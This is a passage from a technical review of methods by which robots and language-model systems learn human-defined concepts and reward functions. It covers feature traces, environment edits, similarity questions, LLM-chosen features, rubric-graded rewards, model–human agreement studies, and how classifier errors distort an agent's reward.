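The constant α sets the size of the step. The weights act as penalties here. If the laptop feature adds up to 6 along the planned path and 2 along the pushed one, and α is 0.5, its weight rises from 0 to 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. The robot then plans a new path that stays farther from the laptop. The program changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, because earlier work found that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time.

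A person can also build a reward from scratch by teaching each feature with its own traces and then demonstrating the task a few times. The program adjusts the feature weights until the paths the reward favours have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations.

Later systems ask for other kinds of help. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, a robot uses the user's intervention to learn a feature that describes its failure, then uses that feature to correct its behaviour. In an experiment with 48 people and household tasks, this improved the robot's performance and the users' ratings of workload and usability. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), the robot identifies features it knows but that the demonstrations have not covered well, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in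 a user study with a real arm, it recovered the reward significantly better than a robot that asked at random or one that received data without asking for it.

### How well feature traces worked

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues first tested FERL with traces from an expert on a real arm with seven joints. They taught six features, including distance from the table, closeness to a laptop and keeping a cup upright. They compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The feature involving two objects needed more, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

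The researchers had to limit the network's input to get these results. A full description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and with so few traces the network often picked up accidental correlations among them. The researchers reduced the input to 36 numbers and trained on positions or on orientations, but not both at once. FERL has not been shown to work on camera images.

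The user study ran online because of the pandemic. Twelve people, most of them young men and all with a technical background, dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After a practice round of ten traces with feedback, each gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person, which counts for more in front of the person than at their side. The features learned from these novices' traces had much smaller errors than untrained networks. Their errors did not differ significantly from those of an expert who used the same simulator (p = 0.096), but a real difference could easily go undetected with only 12 people. Several participants said they knew which trace they wanted to give but found it frustrating to draw with a mouse.

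The next experiments tested whether the features lead to better rewards. In three tasks, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. The baseline trained a neural network to infer the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. It also had access to the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, compared with 31 for a trace. With expert input, FERL's reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data. The baseline's error did not fall steadily with more demonstrations, and it varied much more between sets of demonstrations. FERL also did better when novices had taught the missing feature in the simulator, even though the baseline learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm.

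FERL's advantage is less clear when people have to teach every feature. With expert traces, FERL still did better overall. In the task with three features, it received up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, while the rival method received up to 30 demonstrations. On a task with only the simple table feature, both methods led to equally good behaviour. With the novices' features, FERL had no significant advantage.

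The researchers attribute this result to noise in the novices' features and the difficulty of judging three-dimensional distances on a flat screen. The comparison also favoured the rival method, because all of its data came from an expert on the real arm. But an expert gave the demonstrations that combined the novices' features, so a novice working alone could do worse. One imperfect feature can evidently still help when the others are reliable, but the study gives no evidence that untrained people can build a whole reward this way.

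### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Guiding the arm changes many things at once. Moving it away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and any of these changes could be the reason the user guided it that way. Other preferences do not concern the robot's position. If the user wants a cup and a laptop on a table kept apart, no movement of the arm can show that preference.

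In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene, such as the laptop, until the motion is acceptable. The feature only falls over the recorded edit, as it does over a trace, so an edit gives as many ordered pairs as a trace of equal length. With an edit, the robot's speed, posture and path also cannot explain the change, because they stayed the same. It can still be unclear which change in the scene mattered, since moving the laptop away from the robot may also move it closer to a cup.

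To learn from such edits, a network needs information about how the robot and the objects relate. The researchers tried two designs. The relational model receives the hand's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and properties such as "open" or "fragile". The graph model receives the objects' positions and learns the relevant relations itself, including those between objects.

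They compared these designs with FERL's network on three simulated problems:

- The robot should avoid a laptop. All the networks learned this from traces of the robot's movement. From edits, only the relational model learned it equally well. The graph models marked too wide an area, and FERL's input contained too little information about the scene.
- The robot should avoid a laptop but can ignore the cup beside it. From movements of the robot, no network learned that the laptop was what mattered, and all of them marked the place where the two objects had first stood. After edits that moved only the laptop, the relational model came close to the true feature.
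- The robot should avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. This test used movements of the robot with an open cup, plus an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one, along which the feature should stay constant. FERL's network has no input for an object's properties, so it treated both cups alike. The graph models learned almost perfectly that a closed cup does not matter.

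The second problem gives the best reason to think that edits carry information that traces lack. This evidence is early, because the researchers made all the traces themselves and are still planning a user study. Sliding a virtual laptop aside may be quick, but on a real table people would have to reset the scene between repetitions.

### Judging which behaviours are alike

Traces and edits require a person who knows which feature to teach, but some people may not be able to break down what they care about into separate features. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead show the person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike, without mentioning features. A person who cares about the cup's height and its distance from the laptop will pair a short path with a long one if both keep the cup low and far from the laptop.

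An answer chooses one of three pairs, so it provides at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A network φ computes an embedding of each trajectory, and the distance d between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the program minimises

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. Suppose that α = 1, d(A, B) = 0.5, d(A, C) = 2 and d(B, C) = 1. The first part is 0, because C is already far enough from A. The second is 0.5, so training pushes C away from B and pulls A and B together. Differences that people ignore when they judge similarity gradually drop out of the embedding.

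Unlike a pairwise comparison, the question isn't about what the person wants, so the same embedding can serve someone who wants the mug near the laptop and someone who wants it far away. For each new preference, the program only has to fit a small reward network on top of the embedding, using pairwise comparisons.

The researchers tested this with simulated users in a small grid world and with a simulated robot arm, where each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. The users' preferences combined four features that the program had to discover. One set of rival methods trained the embedding on pairwise comparisons from one, 10 or 50 simulated people. With 1,000 questions each, SIRL predicted new preferences better than all the rivals in both settings. With 100 questions on the arm, SIRL did no better than a network with random weights. Random weights also often beat the embeddings trained on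 comparisons. The researchers suggest that those embeddings had picked up accidental correlations.

In the user study, ten people, mostly with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions and then 100 pairwise comparisons for a preference the researchers assigned. The simulated arm had two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. An embedding trained on all 1,000 similarity answers predicted those features with half the error of a random network and gave significantly better predictions of people's preferences. It worked almost as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out, so a new user might not need to answer any similarity questions.

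The benefit was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the angle they viewed the arm from, and some struggled when two features pointed to different pairs. The method assumes that people weigh features the same way whatever their current preference, and these reports cast some doubt on that. The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered, so the study did not test whether the questions can uncover features that nobody has named.

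A similarity question requires a person to compare three pairs instead of one, so each answer probably takes longer than the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed per comparison. At ten seconds each, 100 questions would take about 17 minutes.

The numbers in SIRL's embedding also have no names, so a user cannot refer to one in an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop". The user can only express that preference through more comparisons.

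### Comparing two states on one feature

A feature can matter in one situation and not in another. Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is off. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the person's underlying preference for safety stays the same in both cases, and only the importance of the distance changes. Their method starts with a feature the robot already has and trains a small network to adjust its value to the context. They call the result a calibrated feature.

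For example, one simulated user's rule uses a distance scale from 0 (at the stove) to 1 (the maximum distance counted). A distance of 0.9 scores 1 when the stove is at half heat and 0.61 when it is at full heat. When the stove is off, every distance scores 1.

To teach this, the robot shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects the feature, for instance by keeping its distance from the stove. The person can choose either state or say they are equivalent. The program fits the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the calibrated feature in place of the reward. "Equivalent" is particularly useful because it can show the robot that distance stops mattering in some contexts. The method assumes that the person can judge one feature while ignoring everything else in the scene. It also needs the basic features in advance, and traces could provide these.

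In three simulated tabletop tasks, the method and the baselines each used 100 preparatory questions when the context affected one feature, and 300 when it affected three. The baselines' questions were ordinary preference comparisons. Each method then learned ten new rewards from further comparisons. With calibrated features, the method needed a tenth as many of these comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15 per cent more accurate when only five to ten were available. The advantage was smaller when the context affected all three features. The tenfold reduction doesn't count the 100 or 300 preparatory questions, so the total saving grows with the number of rewards that reuse the same features.

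The learned features often failed to reflect that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. The researchers attribute this to random questions that missed important parts of the state space. In the simulation, the stove's heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so hardly any questions can have shown a stove that was exactly off. This is the problem of rare positive examples again, and the researchers suggest active learning as one remedy.

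In an in-person study, twelve people answered 50 practice questions, then 100 about a utensil's distance from a person and 100 about its distance from a stove. They then rated the original feature and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers, without knowing which was which. All the trained versions scored significantly better than the original. Ratings were higher with 50 answers than with 25, but levelled off between 50 and 100. Each session lasted 70 to 90 minutes, including instructions and ratings, so a question took at most about 20 seconds and probably much less.

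Six of the 12 participants described roughly the same preference about distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations. Seven agreed about the stove. A shared starting point would therefore help many users, but it would not replace their own answers.

### Comparisons with a stated reason

A person can also compare two options both overall and feature by feature. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a mushroom-picking task. The person says which of two mushrooms is better overall and which is better on each feature, such as colour and size, then describes what mattered for the choice. The reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each feature, so the program can fit the overall and feature answers together, and it gives the two kinds equal weight.

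If a person explains a choice between two mushrooms by colour and smell, the program infers that the other four of their six features made no difference. It then swaps the values of those four features between the mushrooms, in every possible combination, and keeps the person's answer. This gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 extra comparisons from a single answer.

These extra comparisons can be wrong if the person leaves out something that mattered. Suppose colour gives mushroom A a lead of 1, and weight and height, which the person did not mention, each add 0.6 to that lead. After the program swaps the two mushrooms' weights and heights, B leads by 0.2, but A is still labelled as better. Peng and colleagues reduce such errors by swapping only values that occur in the pair. If both mushrooms smell the same, the person has no reason to mention smell, and swapping it changes nothing.

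With simulated users, the full method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method using only pairwise comparisons. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Leaving out either the feature answers or the descriptions made the results slightly worse.

Thirty-six people then answered 30 questions each, in three groups of 12. One group gave only overall choices, one added the feature comparisons, and one added both the comparisons and a description. The third group's answers trained the most accurate rewards, and its members did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than the first group. The second group did take longer and found it harder to describe their preferences. This is odd because the third group had to answer everything the second did and also write a description. With only 12 people per group, differences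 between the participants may explain it, and a larger study is needed to test whether the extra input really takes no extra effort.

The participants also calculated each mushroom's score from a reward function the researchers had given them, so they could see which features mattered. People judging by their own taste may leave out more of the features that matter to them, or give reasons that do not match their choices.

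Hwang and colleagues also attach reasons to comparisons, but their method does not require separate answers for each feature. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of rival methods when test conditions differ from the training data, and up to twice the performance when an agent trains on the learned reward for a new task.

In a second test, Peng and colleagues used descriptions that people had written about flights, such as "american or delta prefered". They used GPT-4 to list which of eight features, including airline, price and number of stops, mattered in each description. The full method again learned faster than plain comparisons, even though the descriptions were messy and the researchers had put little work into the prompt. GPT-4 only had to match the words to a fixed list, and the program already had the value of every feature for each flight.

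## Concepts supplied by language models

A pretrained model can take over more of the teaching than GPT-4 did in the flight experiment. If a user asks for "something that can hold water", a language model can identify which kinds of object the phrase covers, and a detector can find those objects in the robot's camera image. Together they ground the concept without labels from the user. The user still has to supply the description, usually some demonstrations, and some check that the model interprets the words as the user intended.

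### Picking out the relevant objects

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, applied this idea to imitation learning, in which a robot learns a policy by copying demonstrations. Their method, called LGA, takes a camera image, a short task description and a set of demonstrations, and hides everything in the image that has nothing to do with the task:

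1. A program turns the image into text, listing the objects in view and where they are.
2. A language model reads the task description and picks the items on the list that matter.
3. The program turns the selection back into an image, with 1 for each pixel of a relevant object and 0 everywhere else.

The policy trains on these masks and never receives the words. It therefore cannot learn an accidental link between, say, the background and the right action, the way Hwang and colleagues' reward model did with the colour of the cubes.

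The experiments used a simulated arm and a world with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. GPT-4 judged whether each of these was relevant to a task, answering up to 110 yes-or-no questions per task that a person would otherwise have to answer. The 13 test scenarios included picking up "something to drink water out of" and sweeping a block without touching a pan. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, policies trained on the masks did consistently better than policies trained on the full images. Policies trained on the features GPT-4 chose did about as well as those trained on features that 18 people chose by hand. People also took significantly less time to correct GPT-4's list than to write their own.

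The simulator made this easier than it would be in a home, because it named and outlined every object without error and a program gave the demonstrations. Three of the researchers decided which objects fitted each description, so the results show that GPT-4's classification of objects as something to drink from resembles theirs. On a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the method learned each of two tasks from a single demonstration. Most of its failures happened because a captioning model could not describe an object the system had already found.

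LGA also assumes that everything that matters is a visible object or property that can be described in words. The researchers note that relative position may be hard to capture this way. The method suits a concept like "something to drink from", but they did not test concepts like "near the can".

### Inferring an unstated preference from a pair of demonstrations

Task descriptions omit some preferences. Someone who asks a robot to throw away a can may also want it to keep clear of electronics on the way, but LGA will hide a laptop that the request does not mention. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for such preferences in the demonstrations.

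Their program looks for pairs of demonstrations of the same task in which the movements differ by more than a set distance but LGA produces the same mask for both scenes. The task description cannot explain such a difference, so the program attributes it to an unstated preference. In one demonstration, for example, the robot walks straight across a shirt on the floor, and in another it goes around a drill. GPT-4 receives the task, a text description of both scenes, and the information that the behaviour differed, and returns several possible preferences with a probability for each.

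The program then calculates the entropy of these probabilities to decide whether to ask the user. Entropy is low when one explanation is much more likely than the others and high when several are about equally likely. If GPT-4 gives one explanation 80 per cent and two others 10 per cent each, the entropy is 0.92 bits. That is below the researchers' threshold of 1.0, so the program accepts the leading explanation. Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 2 bits, so the program asks the user to state the preference in words. GPT-4 then chooses the relevant features again with the preference added to the task description.

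The first tests covered nine hidden preferences that most people share, such as sweeping around a hot stove. Each policy was trained on 20 demonstrations, ten with the relevant feature in the scene and ten without. The method tended to beat both LGA and plain imitation, but the difference was significant in only four of the nine cases. Each test used five states, which may have been too few to detect a difference in the other cases.

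The second experiment concerned personal preferences, such as a favourite food or an object to avoid, which a language model could not infer. GPT-4's probabilities were more evenly spread here (p = 0.005), as expected if entropy is a good signal for when to ask the user. Twelve people stated their preferences in ordinary language, and policies trained on these statements did better than policies that relied on GPT-4's guesses. Success was judged against a feature list that each participant had compiled, so this experiment, unlike the first, measured agreement with individual users. Participants also found stating a preference much less effort than correcting a list of features.

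The entropy rule does not protect against a confident mistake. Suppose the user steers around the drill because it is sharp, but GPT-4 assigns 90 per cent probability to "avoids electronics". The robot will go around laptops and walk over knives without asking the user. In the Spot demonstration, the robot avoided a laptop after one demonstration with a drill. This counted as a success because the researchers had assumed a user who wanted to avoid electronics.

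### Editing features after a correction

A user often notices a missing or wrong feature only when the robot misbehaves. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), responds to spoken or typed complaints by changing the robot's list of features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, as in FERL, and demonstrations set the weights. After each correction, GPT-4o makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

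- Add: if the existing features do not cover the correction, it proposes a new one and writes the program code that computes it.
- Generalise: it infers the purpose of the correction and widens narrow features to match, so that "distance to the laptop" becomes "distance to electronic objects".
- Mask: it goes through the features one at a time and drops those that are irrelevant.

The researchers built seven scenarios in a 9 × 9 grid to test whether all three edits matter. In one version, the user says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot needs a feature for distance to any source of heat. They scored the learned behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that only adds features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and one that starts with a long list and only removes features scored between 0.43 and 1.00. Asking GPT-4o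 for a complete new list in a single step scored between 0.64 and 0.99.

In a separate test with 105 trials of each type of edit, GPT-4o made the wrong change nine times when adding, six times when generalising and four times when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. Some errors may do little harm, because an unneeded feature can end up with a weight near zero after learning from the demonstrations.

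The researchers also describe a sequence of five corrections that shows why good behaviour is weak evidence that a robot has learned a good concept. A robot carrying coffee has learned to avoid a laptop. When a phone appears right beside the laptop, the robot steers clear of both, and the user is satisfied. The robot has no feature for the phone, but this becomes apparent only when someone takes the laptop away. After the correction "Don't spill on my phone too", GPT-4o generalises from laptops to all electronics.

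Twelve people using a simulator typed corrections to teach preferences that the researchers had assigned. They gave FLEX significantly higher ratings for task performance, understanding of their intent and freedom from side effects than they gave the method that only adds features. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real robot arm, and FLEX again recovered the assigned reward.

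FLEX also shows how a model's idea of "near" can differ from the user's. GPT-4o writes the code for a distance feature by following an example in its instructions, which counts an object only when the robot's hand is within 0.4 of it, presumably in metres. Bobu and colleagues' "near" ends at 0.3 metres. No user chose either number. Demonstrations can change how heavily the feature counts but not the distance at which it takes effect. If the user says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX looks only for a feature to edit and ignores the request for more distance. Its developers acknowledge this, and add that a language model's common sense handles widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. One remedy would be to let GPT-4o write the feature and then adjust it with Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' comparisons of two states.

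### A reward made of ten named concepts

For text, the concepts that people care about are qualities such as "truthful" or "readable", which no object detector can find. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, build a reward model for language-model responses out of ten of them: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

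r(x, y) = w₁(x) c₁(x, y) + w₂(x) c₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) c₁₀(x, y)

where cₖ(x, y) is the response's score on concept k and wₖ(x) is the importance of that concept for this prompt. One small network computes the scores and another the weights. Both work from embeddings produced by LLaMA-2 7B, an older language model. The difference between two responses' rewards then predicts which one a person prefers, through the Bradley-Terry formula.

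Suppose response A beats response B by 1 on correctness, loses by 2 on readability, and they are equal on everything else. For a medical question, the weights might be 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for readability. A then leads by 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, and the model predicts a 55 per cent chance that a person chooses A. For a children's story with the weights reversed, A trails by 1.0 and the chance falls to 27 per cent. A user who disagrees with a prediction can see whether a concept score or a weight is responsible, which is not possible with an ordinary reward model.

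The first network outputs a mean and a variance for each concept score, with the variance representing the score's uncertainty. It treats the ten uncertainties as independent, unlike the stochastic bottleneck models described earlier. Training it requires labels showing which of two responses is better on a given concept. With ten concepts per pair, these labels are expensive, so the program has to choose which ones to collect.

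### Choosing which concept label to buy

Laguna and colleagues' best rule picks the label with the highest expected information gain. Let p be the probability that the first response in a pair wins on a given concept. The program draws several versions of the model that are all plausible given the labels so far, and each version gives its own p. The gain is

gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

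where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative. The order given here is the standard one.

Two labels can have the same average p of 0.5 but different expected information gains. Suppose every version of the model gives 0.5 for the first label. They all predict that the two responses are equally good on this concept, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the second label, half the versions give 0.9 and half give 0.1. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, but the predictions conflict, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Uncertainty sampling would rate the two labels as equally useful, while expected information gain avoids spending money on labels like the first. Bıyık and colleagues use the same quantity to choose pairwise comparisons.

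The researchers compared this rule with three others. One chose labels at random, and another chose those with the highest variance. The third favoured concepts whose scores, if altered, would most change the predicted reward difference, with a small bonus for variance.

The data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of 63,967 prompts with four responses each, written by 17 language models. GPT-4o supplied all the concept labels by comparing two responses on each of the ten concepts and scoring the comparison from 0 to 1. In each round, the program requested 320 labels and retrained. The researchers ran each rule with five random seeds.

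Labelling ten concepts for one pair per training prompt would require about 450,000 labels. At ten seconds per label, this would take a person about 1,240 hours, compared with 53 minutes for one round of 320 labels.

Choosing labels by expected information gain raised concept accuracy fastest, followed by choosing them by influence. Choosing by variance made little difference. Preference accuracy was about the same under all four rules, so better-chosen labels gave a more accurate account of why the model prefers a response but did not improve its prediction of which response wins.

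That second finding is weak evidence about human preferences, because no person labelled anything in this experiment. The researchers calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten concept labels, so those concepts explain every preference, whereas real people may also care about humour or tact. The researchers attribute the unsteady preference results to noisy or biased feedback, which here can only come from GPT-4o's scores.

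They also repeated the experiment with embeddings from the newer Llama 3 8B, where extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that the model was trained on UltraFeedback and that its embeddings therefore already contained the answers. The same problem could affect any label savings measured on public data with a recent model.

### Rubrics graded by a language model

Developers now use a related design to train language models with reinforcement learning. In place of ten fixed concepts, each task has its own rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a language model marks each response against it. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a language model write the rubrics too. A response's reward is

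score = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

with weights of 5 for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones. If a rubric has one critical, two major and one minor criterion, and a response meets the critical one and one major one, it scores 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67.

The system builds a rubric without any human writing or ranking. The language model drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one whose criteria best separate the answers of a stronger model from those of a weaker one. Further steps add missing criteria and remove any that the weaker model meets clearly more often than the stronger one. A "good" answer is therefore roughly one that is typical of the stronger model. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics scored 4.5 per cent higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than one trained on rubrics from the best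 competing generator.

The researchers used human labels to check the grader, the model that decides whether a response meets a criterion. They compared its decisions with expert judgments on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs and report high agreement. Other projects use far fewer labels. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model on 20,000 samples with rubric rewards and checked the grader on 200 cases labelled by doctors. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a check on 664 rubric items labelled by two of its researchers.

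These checks usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the step-wise study, the grader and the researchers agreed on 89.3 per cent of items. If both had labelled at random with the same rates of "yes", they would have agreed on about 55 per cent, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.76. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 between their training grader and the doctors, and 0.72 between GPT-4.1 and the doctors. They caution that model grading cannot fully prevent a misspecified reward.

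In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and science questions with five graders and found that the results varied substantially depending on the grader. Averaging the five graders' scores did no better than using the best single grader. Giving more weight to confident graders and leaving out responses on which the graders disagreed did better than using any single grader.

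Some developers choose a grader without any human labels. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose its grader from five candidates by comparing its judgments of 40 responses with the majority view of three leading models. This takes little effort, but it assumes that models that agree with each other also agree with people.

### Agreement between models and people

Several studies test that assumption on different kinds of judgment. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a model judged whether a chatbot had inappropriately agreed with its user. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers judgments of whether a response broke a given rule. *NormasTCU* (2026) covers the relevance of documents to search queries, and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) covers suggestions for improving user interfaces.

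| Study | Kappa between model and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | 0.84 (majority of three) | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 (six individuals, pooled) | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| *NormasTCU* | mostly 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations* | 0.48 (majority) | 0.72 (mean) |

Models come close to people on the first two tasks and fall well short on the others. Better instructions and newer models narrow the gap. In the interface study, GPT-5.4 reached only 0.40 until the researchers added an instruction to judge conservatively, and the later GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

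The models' errors also tend to be false positives. In the chatbot study, the model disagreed with the human majority on 24 of 299 examples, and in all 24 the model's label was "yes" while most people answered "no". The models in the search study and the interface study also gave too many positive labels. Collecting more labels from the same model cannot average out this bias, but a few dozen human labels can reveal it.

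In the search study, the models agreed with each other more closely (0.63 to 0.91) than most of them did with people, so a grader can match three leading models well and still fail to capture what people mean.

Agreement with a majority is also a poor guide to agreement with one user. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn. The paper reports that the model's yes-or-no judgments scored 0.93 against the winning label when all five people agreed, and 0.755 when only two had chosen it. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the examples.

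Some tests of whether a model may replace human annotators favour the majority by design. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a simulation in which a larger and a smaller group of annotators hold different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did. *AltRA-Test* recommends a variant of the test for researchers who want to represent each group. A user with an unusual idea of "safe" is like an annotator in the smaller group.

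The six annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* applied a written rule that someone else had chosen, whereas users who teach a concept apply their own. Stretcu and colleagues' volunteers got better classifiers from their own labels than from crowd workers' labels, and there is little reason to expect a language model that reads the crowd workers' instructions to avoid this problem entirely.

Showing the model some human labels may help. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), models judged whether responses respected privacy, and they matched the researchers' own labels better when they also saw how several people had labelled the examples. The test had only 30 items, and in one condition the model saw people's labels for the response it was judging. A fairer condition showed only the labels for another response to the same item.

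*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) comes closest to the situation of a user with a private concept. Thirty-seven non-programmers built personal filters for online content by labelling examples, writing rules and telling a language model what they wanted. Descriptions gave relatively good classifiers and worked well for clear, general preferences. Participants preferred to label examples when they felt a preference but could not define it. When a description failed, they often pasted the misclassified examples into it, which is in effect labelling.

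A user could check a language model's version of a concept by labelling a small sample of states. If the user labels 50 random states and agrees with the model on 45, the true rate of agreement is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. Random states are a poor test of a rare concept, though, because few or none of them will be positive examples. It would be better to use 25 states that the model labels positive and 25 that it scores as borderline. The first group would expose false positives, and the second would show where the model's boundary for the concept differs from the user's. At the pace of Bobu and colleagues' expert, 50 labels take about a minute.

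## Turning a learned concept into a reward, and what its errors do

An agent can recognise a concept without acting on it. The grounding changes the agent's behaviour only when its output is part of the reward the agent trains on, and any errors in the grounding then become errors in the reward.

### Penalties, flags and weights

Soni and colleagues used a penalty of 2 per step for the storage area. The total penalty grows with every step that the classifier labels as inside the area, so an agent that has to cross it still has a reason to leave quickly.

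A preference for the agent to visit a place needs a different method. If the agent received 2 for every step inside the area, it would get more reward by staying there than by delivering the ladder. If it received 2 for every entry, it would walk in and out repeatedly. Soni and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a memory flag that turns true when the agent first reaches a state where the concept holds and then stays true. The agent gets the bonus only on the step that turns the flag true. The flag has to be part of the state, because otherwise an agent outside the area could not tell whether it had already collected the bonus. This method is also sensitive to errors, since a single false positive gives the agent the whole bonus.

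The penalty is a special case of the weighted sum of features that FERL and FLEX use. The weights set the rate at which the agent trades one concept against another. With a weight of −2 for the storage area and a reward of −0.0045 per step, one step inside the area lowers the total reward as much as 444 steps elsewhere. Few people could name such a rate, which is a reason to fit the weights to demonstrations or corrections.

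### What a few missed cells do

In the ladder task, the agent earns 1 for the delivery and 2 for picking up a broken ladder. Let n be the number of steps in the storage area that the classifier recognises, and d the number of extra steps that the plank route takes. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the broken-ladder route beats the plank route by

2 − 2n + 0.0045 × d

A visit to the storage area takes at least two steps, because the agent has to enter and then pick up the ladder. If the classifier recognises two of these steps, the plank route would have to be 445 steps longer before the agent preferred the storage area. That cannot happen on a 7 × 7 grid, so a perfect classifier always keeps the agent out. If the classifier recognises only one step, the penalty exactly cancels the bonus and the agent takes the shorter route.

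Suppose instead that the classifier misses two neighbouring cells at the edge of the area, and that the agent can reach the broken ladder from them. The classifier is still right about 47 of the grid's 49 cells, or 96 per cent. An agent that enters and leaves through the missed cells incurs no penalty, so n is 0 and the route earns 2 more than the plank route. Training maximises the total reward, so a fully trained agent will take this route and commit a violation on every delivery.

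The more routes there are, the more likely the classifier is to miss at least one. If it has a 1 per cent chance of missing each of 50 independent routes, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The search that trains the agent is good at finding a missed route. This probably partly explains why Bobu and colleagues' spatial concepts worked less well as goals than as classifiers.

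A larger penalty does not help with cells that the classifier misses, because it never applies there. It also makes false positives more harmful. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks the only cell from which the agent can use the crafting station. The agent spends at least two steps there, so a delivery that would have earned 0.91 now earns −3.09 or less. If attempts end after 100 steps, an agent that does nothing loses only 0.45, so the agent will learn to stand still.

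Other errors do not affect the agent's behavior. If the classifier misses a far corner of the storage area and no useful route passes through it, the agent behaves exactly as it would with a perfect classifier, but the same error matters if the planks are in that corner. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot show whether a concept is good enough, because it does not show whether the errors are in states that could change the agent's choice.

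### Learning only as much as the decision needs

Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, used this idea to build a method of asking questions. In their setting, a program recommends a product, such as a car, to a user who cares about a concept of their own. A parent may call a car "safe" because of its air bags and child restraints, while a driver of fast cars may call one safe because of its brakes and roll bars. The program doesn't know what the user means by the concept or how much the user values it.

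The value of a product x is

u(x; w, c) = r(x; w) + w_b × c(x)

where r is the value of the product's ordinary features, w holds the user's weights, c(x) is 1 if the product satisfies the user's concept and 0 if not, and w_b is the bonus for satisfying it. The program keeps a set W of all the weights, and a set V of all the definitions, that fit the answers so far. The maximum regret of recommending x is the most that the user could lose by taking it:

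MR(x) = the largest value of u(x′; w, c) − u(x; w, c), over every available product x′, every w in W and every c in V

The program recommends the product with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax regret. When the minimax regret reaches zero, the recommended product is the best one, whatever uncertainty remains.

A small example shows how this works with three cars:

| Car | Value of ordinary features | Side air bags | Roll bars |
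|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yes | no |
| B | 8 | no | yes |
| C | 3 | yes | yes |

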